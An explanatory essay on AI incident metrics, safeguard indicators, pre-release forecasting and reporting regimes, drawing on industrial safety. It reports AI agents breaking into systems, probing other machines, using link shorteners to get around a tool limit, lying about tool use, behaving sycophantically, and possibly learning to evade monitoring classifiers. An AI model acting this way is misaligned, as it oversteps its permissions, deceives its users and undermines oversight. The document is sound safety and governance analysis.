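A developer can measure how close a model comes to the serious behaviour itself instead of relying on fixed ratios. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating each query as having its own probability of producing the behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single test will almost certainly show a refusal, but a tester who repeats the request many times can measure the remaining risk.

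The method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, of the kind that the product will receive.
2. Estimate each query's probability of producing the behaviour, either by generating many answers or, for a specific answer, by reading its probability directly from the model.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a line that relates how high the probability is to how rare such a query is.
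4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. If p is a query's probability of producing the behaviour, its score is −log(−log p). The fitted relation is then:

log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

In practical terms, if the worst query's probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The exponent has gone from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Continuing at that rate gives:

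| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 (forecast) |

A tester who generated one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would most likely have seen nothing wrong. According to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that works about 2% of the time, often enough for a determined person to succeed by repeating it.

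Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, which included samples as small as 100, this fell to 72%. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release an unsafe model.

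The researchers also gave a model many sets of instructions for jobs in sales, medicine and other fields, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

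The line also depends on ten queries, so a slightly different sample can change the forecast considerably. The tests extended the line by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a product's 50 million daily conversations requires a factor of 50,000. The researchers expect the method to work at such scales but have not shown that it does. The method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the sample, which is false when attackers adapt or customers give an agent a new kind of job. Generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries is affordable for a chatbot, but 100,000 runs of an agent that works for hours would cost too much.

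Within those limits, the approach has a sounder basis than an accident triangle. It compares a serious behaviour with rarer cases of the same behaviour, so it does not assume that cheating and sabotage have a common cause. A developer can also repeat the measurement on each new model instead of relying on a ratio from the previous one.

### Which minor events to track

Developers still need to identify precursors of serious events that they cannot test thousands of times. As in industry, a minor event counts as a precursor only if an investigator can describe how it could lead to the serious one. It is especially worth tracking if it stopped short of the serious event because of luck, the model's lack of skill, or a safeguard that other users may not have.

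Two recent events would qualify as precursors to a break-in. In the first, an OpenAI agent noticed that a computing resource had gone missing and began logging in to other machines. It tried to log in to other employees' machines without good reason, but failed. OpenAI judged the event to be of low severity, which fairly describes the harm. But apparently only the access controls kept the agent out of those employees' machines.

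The second comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2026 that Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside organisation's server. The effect was minimal, and Anthropic considers the case much less severe than the summer's intrusions. But many serious break-ins include this step, and the damage then depends largely on what the server holds and what the agent does next.

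A chatbot's mistake about a tax rule would not qualify as a precursor to a break-in, because nobody could describe how it might have turned into one. The developer should still count the mistake as a harm if it costs the user money.

A coding agent that writes the expected answer into a program after its user has said that only passing the test matters would not belong on the list of precursors to serious harm. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that cheating with permission is a weak predictor of wider misbehaviour, although they studied permission given during training rather than by a customer. If the user had asked for a working program and the agent had hidden the hard-coded answer, the event would belong on the list as a precursor to an agent concealing something more important.

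Some events are hard to classify without knowing why a restriction existed. When Claude used link-shortening services to get around a limit in its web tool, it may only have avoided a technical inconvenience. But if the limit was meant to stop an agent from sending private data to outside addresses, the same workaround shows that the safeguard doesn't work.

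## Leading indicators and measures of safeguards

A company can count precursors only after something goes wrong, but it can check beforehand whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are the technical and human measures that prevent incidents or limit their harm. Safety specialists usually call measurements of safeguards leading indicators, but they disagree about what the term means.

### The dispute over "leading" and "lagging"

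The Baker panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators of process safety instead of leading ones. Hopkins, a sociologist, argues in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that the panel misdescribed the mistake. BP's injury rate misled its managers because it measured everyday injuries, and a lagging count of leaks and fires would have been useful to them. The panel's own recommendation supports this view, since the indicator it most wanted BP to adopt was a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, all of which are past events.

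Hopkins found similar confusion in HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The guide covers three kinds of measure but sorts them into leading and lagging in three different ways:

| Kind of measure | Example | By the guide's definitions | In most of its examples | As inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
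| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on time | Neither | Leading | Leading |
| Test failures | Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail when needed | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins thinks it matters little whether a measure is called leading or lagging, as long as it shows how well the company's risk controls work. Measures of activity, such as the share of alarm tests done on time, show this least well. A plant can fall behind on its tests while every alarm works, or do every test on time and find that many alarms are broken.

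He would give priority to failures in use, because each one means that a possible accident has already got past at least one safeguard. If such failures are too rare to give a meaningful rate, the company should move back along the chain of causes only until it finds events it can count. How far depends on the size of the organisation. A whole industry may have enough deaths each year to calculate a useful rate, while a single site can go for years without a death. Similarly, the developer of a popular chatbot can count bad medical answers directly, but a developer worried about its agent shutting down a hospital network has to count events several steps earlier.

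The journal *Safety Science* published Hopkins's article in 2009 with responses from academics and practitioners. In *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, Mazri (2024) sorts the responses into two camps. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson defended the distinction between leading and lagging indicators, though they disagreed about what it meant. Woods, Wreathall and Zwetsloot wanted to discuss more pressing questions, such as whether indicators help an organisation to learn.

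Wreathall noted that safety specialists borrowed the terms "leading" and "lagging" from economics, where a leading indicator changes before the economy turns. Mazri thinks the borrowing caused the trouble. Economists largely agree on what a turning point is, but in safety it could be a leak, the failure of a safeguard or a change in how a company is run. Dyreborg and others concluded that one indicator can be both leading and lagging. A broken alarm, for example, comes after poor maintenance and before an overfilled tower.

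The debate also left open how a manager can show that good leading indicators result in fewer accidents. A single plant has too few major accidents to check this. Mazri suggests comparing each activity with a more immediate result instead. For example, a plant could check whether alarms serviced on time fail fewer tests. This would show whether the servicing helps, but it would not prove that the plant is less likely to have a major accident.

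### Tiers 3 and 4 of the oil industry's standard

The American Petroleum Institute's four-tier standard puts measures of safeguards in Tier 3 (near misses and demands on safety equipment) and Tier 4 (the company's own safety work). CCPS gives many examples, including these:

| Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| A relief valve opens because the pressure is too high | Share of safety-critical inspections done on time |
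| Pressure or temperature goes outside its safe limits | Share of recommendations from audits and investigations that are overdue |
| An emergency valve sticks open during a test | Share of critical tasks in which workers skipped a step of the procedure |
| Staff find a safety device bypassed without permission | Share of plant changes that went through the required safety review |

An event can count as Tier 3 even if the safety equipment worked. A relief valve that opens correctly prevents a burst vessel, but its opening also shows that something let the pressure rise too far. At Texas City, the start-ups in which liquid rose above the gauge's range would probably have counted too, so BP would have had repeated warnings before the unit exploded.

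One of the most informative Tier 4 measures is the share of operating time during which safety-critical equipment was broken:

time at risk = (hours in production with failed safety equipment ÷ hours in production) × 100%

If a unit runs for 8,000 hours a year and its level alarm is broken for 400 of them, the alarm is broken for 5% of the operating time. This percentage is a better measure than a count of broken alarms because an alarm that stays broken for a month is a bigger problem than one that a technician replaces the same afternoon.

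CCPS accepts that the line between leading and lagging indicators is blurred in these tiers, and says that many companies use near misses as a substitute for a leading indicator. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* argues that a near miss is an unwanted outcome of a failed control, and that people too easily dismiss it as good luck. Both sides want companies to investigate near misses, so they disagree more about the name than the practice.

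The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked for a standard that would let outsiders compare plants, and it was only partly satisfied with the result. Gomez, the board's director of recommendations, set out its criticisms in 2012. Tier 3 and 4 indicators had no standard definitions or common denominator, so nobody could compare one site with another or with a national average. The requirements for publishing them were vague, and the board thought the standard did too little to protect employees who report near misses or insist on repairs.

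Tiers 1 and 2 do have standard definitions, so their figures are comparable, unlike the more plentiful ones. But their events are rare at any one site, which left the figures too sparse for an outsider to use. A statistician working for the board estimated that at many sites they could reliably show only a large change, such as a doubling of the yearly rate. About 80% of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 workers, so most would have even fewer events than the large refinery in the statistician's example.

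The industry replies that the lower tiers were never meant for comparison, and CCPS still calls them too specific to each facility for benchmarking. A refinery and a paper mill do need different lists, but some of the measures, such as the share of inspections done on time, could have one definition across all refineries. The board also wanted someone to test which indicators predict accidents. That would be much easier if many sites recorded the same ones.

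### The share of deadly hazards under control

Construction researchers have proposed a safeguard measure with a single definition. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, describe how an observer visits a crew at work, lists every hazard with enough energy to kill, and checks whether each has an effective control:

score = high-energy hazards with a direct control ÷ all high-energy hazards

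A hazard is "high-energy" if it involves more than 1,500 joules, because earlier research found that contact with that much energy most likely causes a serious injury or death. To save calculation, observers can use a set of 13 icons for common cases, such as a suspended load or work at height. A control counts as "direct" only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is aimed specifically at that hazard.
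2. It removes the energy or brings a worker's exposure below 1,500 joules, provided that staff have installed, checked and used it properly.
3. It still works if someone makes a mistake during the job.

The last condition excludes training, warning signs and instructions to stay alert. A guard over a rotating blade can qualify because it protects workers even when they aren't paying attention.

In the researchers' example, a crew uses a crane to lift a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds 15 hazards, but six of them, including insects and uneven ground, are low-energy. Five of the remaining nine have direct controls; for instance, the power line is switched off and the gas cylinders have been inspected. The other four are the suspended load, its swinging, the moving machine and passing vehicles, and the crew has no adequate protection from them. The score is 5 ÷ 9, or 56%, and the observer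 can also report that all four lack a solid barrier.

Hazards are far more common than injuries, so the score depends less on chance than TRIR does. If a company assesses 1,000 independent hazards and 70% have direct controls, the 95% interval is about 67% to 73%. The real uncertainty is larger because hazards at the same site often share a cause. Even so, a company can collect useful data within a year.

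Oguz Erkal and Hallowell say the score measures the conditions in which people are working now, so they describe it as neither leading nor lagging. They recommend using it to learn and improve rather than to compare companies. They acknowledge that nobody had tested whether it predicts injuries.

The 1,500-joule threshold is also debatable. A 1-kilogram hammer would have to fall about 153 metres to reach it, but could kill a person if it fell 30 metres onto their head. The method is based on the most likely result of contact, so it leaves out some hazards that kill less often. Because every hazard counts equally, a company could raise its score by covering small trenches while cranes continued to swing loads over people.

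### Measures for AI safeguards

AI developers can measure their safeguards in similar ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Runs that a monitor checked ÷ all runs | Safety activity |
| Time to review | Time from a flag to a person's decision | Safety activity |
| Sensitivity on planted cases | Staged incidents caught ÷ staged incidents inserted | Test result |
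| Safeguards switched off | Runs with a required safeguard off ÷ all runs | Condition of the safeguards |
| Overdue fixes | Known flaws past their repair deadline ÷ all known unrepaired flaws | Safety activity |

A monitor's coverage (the share of runs it checks) is hard to interpret without its sensitivity (the share of incidents it catches in those runs). If a monitor checks 95% of runs and catches 40% of planted cases, it will catch about 38% of incidents (0.95 × 0.4), assuming that real incidents resemble the planted ones and are equally common in all runs. Extending the monitor to every run would raise this only to 40%. But if half of the incidents happen in the 5% of runs it doesn't check, it will catch only 20%. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for the agents that can do the most damage.

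The acceptable review time depends on how fast an agent works. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. At that pace, agents could take nearly 4,000 more actions while a flag waits a day for review. An average review time can hide such delays, so a developer should also publish a measure of the longest waits, such as the time within which reviewers decide 95% of cases.

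A quick review is not necessarily a good one. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that human oversight can be nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They recommend assessing whether an AI system's errors stay visible and correctable, as well as whether its output is harmful. A developer can test its reviewers by adding staged cases to their queue and counting how many they stop.

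A company could also adapt the high-energy assessment to agents. It would list each agent's dangerous permissions, such as moving money, deleting customers' data or publishing code, and calculate the share that have a safeguard that would work even if the model made a mistake. An instruction telling the model not to do something would not count, just as a warning sign does not count on a building site. The 1,500-joule threshold has no equivalent for agents, so the company would have to set its own, perhaps based on how much money the agent can move or whether someone can undo the action.

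IST found three conditions in all the intrusions of summer 2026: some safety classifiers were off, the agents ran without live monitoring, and they had a route to the internet. Someone could have checked for these conditions before each run, which suggests that they are also worth recording.

The most useful figure is the number of runs in which all three conditions hold at once. If a company has 1,000 runs and each condition applies to 100 of them, the three could coincide in anywhere from 0 to 100 runs, and the separate percentages would still be 10% each. The company also has to measure the actual conditions rather than the intended ones. Anthropic's test runs had no internet access according to the written instructions, so a count based on those instructions would have shown no connected runs. Trying to connect from inside the test environment would have revealed the error.

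It is unclear how well these conditions predict incidents, because IST examined only cases that had gone wrong, and plenty of harmless security tests may have met the same three conditions. The British testers had also chosen two of them deliberately. To find out how much the combination raises the risk, a developer would have to compare the incident rates of runs with and without it. Even without that comparison, the count is worth keeping because it shows where the developer is relying on the model's good behaviour.

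### A leading indicator that was tested against results

OpenAI has done for one leading indicator what the Chemical Safety Board wanted for refineries, and checked its predictions against later events. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method has four steps:

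1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an AI grader to calculate how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. These rates are the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, after removing identifying information. The main forecasts were for GPT-5.4 and covered 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before the release, then improved the method and registered a second and final set on 20 April 2026. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

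They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content over three changes of model, two of which the researchers analysed in hindsight:

| | Simulation got the direction right | Usual test got the direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
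| All rates | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Three of the usual test's six misses on large changes concerned extremism. The test had recorded no extremist replies from any of the models, so it could not show whether the problem was growing. Without those three cases, the other method would score 9 of 10 and the usual test 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage.

The simulation may work well partly because it looks like ordinary use. Models sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently. An AI detector asked to pick out tests flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of the real ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each set of traditional tests.

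### Why "same as last time" was hard to beat

A forecaster could also skip the simulation and predict that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this simple rule for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
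| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm content | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows how valuable the method can be. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The forecast was much worse for "calculator hacking" (last row), in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and a developer relying on it would have expected an improvement when the problem was about to triple.

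The simulation beat the simple rule for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly inevitable, because the simple rule predicts no change and so does well when rates change little. Developers don't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it does better. They can still treat a large predicted rise as a warning and investigate that behaviour.

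Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests the errors can be fixed, but the next release will test that better than an explanation after the fact.

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the results. If it fails to detect some kind of misbehaviour, both will leave it out, so the forecasts can match the results even when both are wrong. Like other pre-release tests, the simulation also covers too few conversations to show very rare disasters.

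OpenAI's forecasts covered chats but not its coding product, Codex. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and outside systems that keep changing. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's own staff, a second AI system invented the responses that an agent's tools would have given. When this second system had access to the original run and the code, an AI judge picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. A developer would still have to check whether such simulations forecast agents' misbehaviour correctly.

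### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because they have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the public dataset WildChat as a substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

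The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average for the three newest models, and 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. Forecasts this rough can't detect a 50% increase, but they can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies from one that occurs once in 1,000. The public conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, at a rate similar to the real one.

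Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI and could check their forecasts against private records, so this was not an independent replication. They also graded 15 models from four companies on the same public conversations. Anthropic's testing tool had also scored 11 of these models, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. But OpenAI has no access to its rivals' private conversations, so it could not check whether the ranking matched what those companies' users experienced. The grader was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured models trained under similar rules.

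The public data were least useful for the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as misreporting what a task had achieved. Errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most of the WildChat conversations are short exchanges from before agents were common, so outside researchers would need a newer public collection of long agent runs to make comparable forecasts.

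## What happens when incident metrics become targets

An incident count is most reliable when the people who record events have no stake in the total. Once a bonus, a contract or a company's reputation depends on the count, people have a reason to lower it, and they can do so by preventing harm, reclassifying events or not reporting them. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the general tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target.

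### Three ways to lower an injury rate

A firm with 40 recordable injuries in 4 million hours of work has a TRIR of 2.0. If its managers will get a bonus for reaching 1.5 next year, they need to record ten fewer injuries over the same number of hours.

| How the ten injuries leave the count | TRIR | First-aid cases | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm prevents them | 1.5 | No change | 10 fewer |
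| Staff record them as first aid | 1.5 | 10 more | No change |
| Workers keep quiet about them | 1.5 | No change | No change |

Reclassifying an injury can be easy. Under the American rules, closing a cut with stitches is medical treatment, which makes the injury recordable, while closing it with adhesive strips is first aid. An auditor who reads the first-aid log may notice the extra cases. Unreported injuries are harder to detect, because the firm's own records look the same as if the injuries had been prevented. The auditor would need another source, such as insurance claims or an anonymous survey.

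Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors at a large construction site with medical claims in *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (2008). Contractors whose workers described a poor attitude to safety had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% at contractors with a good attitude. If one contractor of each kind recorded 10 injuries, a client who looked only at the logs would think they were equally safe, but the true numbers would be about 53 and 19.

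Cooper's *Take with a large pinch of salt* cites an estimate that employers fail to report roughly half of recordable incidents to the regulator. It also cites a 2015 British study in which 10% of the injuries reported as major were less serious, and 25% of those reported as less serious were major. At those error rates, an employer that reported 100 major injuries and 400 less serious ones would actually have had 190 major injuries.

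Cooper suggests that some of these errors are honest, because employers misunderstand the categories or don't know all the facts, although others have a reason to play an injury down because it could raise their insurance premiums. None of the figures compares similar firms with and without bonuses, so they show how much is missing but not how much of that is due to incentives.

### Contracts and bonuses

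Clients in construction, oil and gas often use TRIR to award contracts. According to Cooper, OSHA disapproves of this practice, which puts small firms at a disadvantage because they tend to have higher rates than large ones.

A strict cut-off also gives the strongest reason to hide injuries to small firms, whose rates are already the least informative because chance affects them most. If a client accepts only bidders with a TRIR below 1.0, a single recordable injury disqualifies a contractor with 100 full-time workers. A doctor's choice between closing a cut with stitches or with strips can decide whether the firm may bid. A contractor with 10,000 workers can have 99 recordable injuries and still qualify, so one doubtful case rarely matters.

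Bonuses can reward the wrong thing even if nobody hides an injury. The Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010 killed nine employees of Transocean, which owned the rig. The company's proxy statement to shareholders the following year described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Transocean based this claim on TRIR and a measure of how severe its incidents could have been. Safety determined a quarter of the executives' annual bonus, and they received about two-thirds of the target for that part. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

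This could happen because nine deaths add only 0.05 to TRIR in a company with 18,000 full-time workers, roughly Transocean's size at the time. A modest fall in cuts and sprains is enough to cancel that out. The board could have overruled the formula, as it had a year earlier when it withheld executives' bonuses after four deaths.

Investors now add to the pressure. *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks* (Hallowell, Oguz Erkal and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 sustainability reports that large companies published in 2021. TRIR appeared in 80% of the reports and a target of zero injuries in 43%. Although 45% described serious injuries and deaths as a priority, only 3% reported on their precursors. The researchers used a convenience sample, mostly of construction and energy companies, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

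They also call zero targets unrealistic and harmful to performance. The first injury of the year makes a zero target unreachable, so a team has a strong reason to hide that injury but much less reason to hide later ones.

### When more reports are good news

A rise in reported near misses can mean that a workplace is getting safer. For example, if a plant has 1,000 near misses in a year and workers report 10% of them, managers see 100 reports. The next year the plant has 800 near misses, but workers now trust the reporting system and report 30% of them, so managers see 240 reports.

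Managers might then be tempted to set a target for more reports, which Hallowell and colleagues also criticise. Workers can meet a quota by reporting trivial hazards. It is safer to make reporting easy, protect the people who report, and check whether their reports lead to repairs.

American aviation has handled reports this way since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

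The government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove identifying details before they share a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, does not use the reports as evidence against them. The FAA can still record a violation it learns about in another way, but it normally waives the fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

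This approach gets NASA candid reports, but NASA warns that their number cannot show how often an event occurs, because people choose whether to report. Investigators and airlines can still learn from each case.

The pilot reporting scheme would need changes before it could work for AI. Companies would be harder to anonymize than pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most advanced models. If a report described an agent that escaped during a month-long research task, removing the company's name might not hide which one ran it. Protecting an individual employee is also easier to justify than protecting a company that profits from the risk.

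### The sycophancy update

AI developers face a further problem because they can train the model itself on the measure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

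OpenAI explained in an account published on 2 May that it had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the new model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so they had no measurement to support their concern. The company went ahead because of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the numbers looked good.

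Nobody had falsified anything. The ratings accurately measured whether users liked an answer, which is different from whether the answer was good for them.

An incident metric could fail in the same way. If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever its incident classifier flags, the model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to cause harm in ways the classifier misses. The developer can check for the second outcome with another classifier that it never uses in training. If flags from the first classifier fall from 1,000 to 100 while flags from the second fall only from 1,000 to 600, much of the apparent improvement probably comes from the model adapting to the first classifier.

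### Who decides what the public learns

AI companies still largely decide for themselves which incidents to disclose and when. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, then waited a month before emailing the government at a public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

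A company can easily make its reporting delay look short if the delay is measured from when it discovers the incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The time from discovery to notification was short, but the police complained of a delay of about two months. Developers should publish the time from event to discovery separately, because otherwise a company that monitors poorly would seem as prompt as one that monitors well.

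Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September 2026 and revealed six more incidents. But a company that writes its own framework also chooses what the framework excludes.

Securities filings add little information about incidents, because American companies generally have to disclose only what is material to investors, and many incidents involve private firms or are too small to qualify. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, often in generic terms. Companies can give such warnings without disclosing whether AI has already caused harm.

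Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, suggest adding AI risks to existing SEC filings. They point to a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report material cyber events. A similar rule for AI would help investors, but an incident can badly hurt one person without affecting a large company's share price.

### The American government's new arrangements

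The White House's AI task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force, is building a reporting channel of its own. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the defence official Emil Michael will design a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety training). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, in October 2026.

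The day after that meeting, the standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It recommends notifying the government and affected parties, sharing information publicly, and scoring severity by criteria set in advance. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no one outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

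These definitions are useful, but companies could still reclassify incidents if penalties ever depended on them. A company could argue that an action was not "significant", much as an employer can argue that a cut needed only first aid. It could also blame a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in something the agent read), because the agencies do not count the resulting actions as uninstructed. Investigators would need the agent's full logs to check that explanation.

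Much of the system is still missing. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the sharing of incident information among areas for future work. The task force has recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cyber incidents voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But that recommendation is aimed at companies affected by AI-driven attacks, not at developers whose own agents attack someone.

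### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, wants legal duties in place of voluntary ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that governments:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
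- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it
- specify which data developers must keep
- test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

One objection to such duties is that reports could be used against the company in court. Hoefer, who favours reporting, acknowledges that a candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to find out. A company that fears this may write vaguer reports or stop looking for near misses.

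A safe harbour answers that objection but raises the opposite one, that companies could escape responsibility by reporting their own incidents. The privacy group EPIC makes a related case in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, which opposes a Senate proposal to limit technology firms' liability. The risk is smaller if the protection covers only the report, because companies would still be liable for the harm and victims could still sue using logs and other evidence.

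A different problem, which Matias and Zhang (2026) raise in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, is that rules for the largest developers miss models that anyone can download. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which such models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. When someone runs a model on a private computer, there may be no developer monitoring it. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose collecting reports from downstream users as well as developers, which would help with this gap and make it harder for one company to control the incident count.

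### Which figures to publish and which reports to protect

Aviation treats accidents and honest mistakes differently, which suggests a way to hold AI developers accountable without discouraging candid reports. Governments could require developers to report events in which an agent entered someone else's systems or a person was seriously harmed, and could publish comparable rates of these events. A company that hides such an event risks exposure, because these events often leave victims or outside records. Near misses, failed escape attempts and employees' concerns would be reported through a protected channel. The public would see descriptions of these cases and the fixes that followed, but no ranking of companies by number of reports.

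GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reports compulsory fits this division only if the reports are strongly protected. Otherwise the company that monitors its agents most closely would give regulators the most evidence against itself. It might work best to start by requiring reports only of near misses that a fixed rule can identify, such as an agent getting past an access control but failing to reach outside systems. Companies could report the rest voluntarily.

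Published rates also need to be checked. Companies that signed the White House's nonbinding accord have until the end of December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor could search a random sample of an agent's logs to estimate what share of incidents the company had recorded. If two companies reported the same incident rate, but one had recorded 60% of its incidents and the other 90%, the first company's true rate would be 50% higher than the second's.
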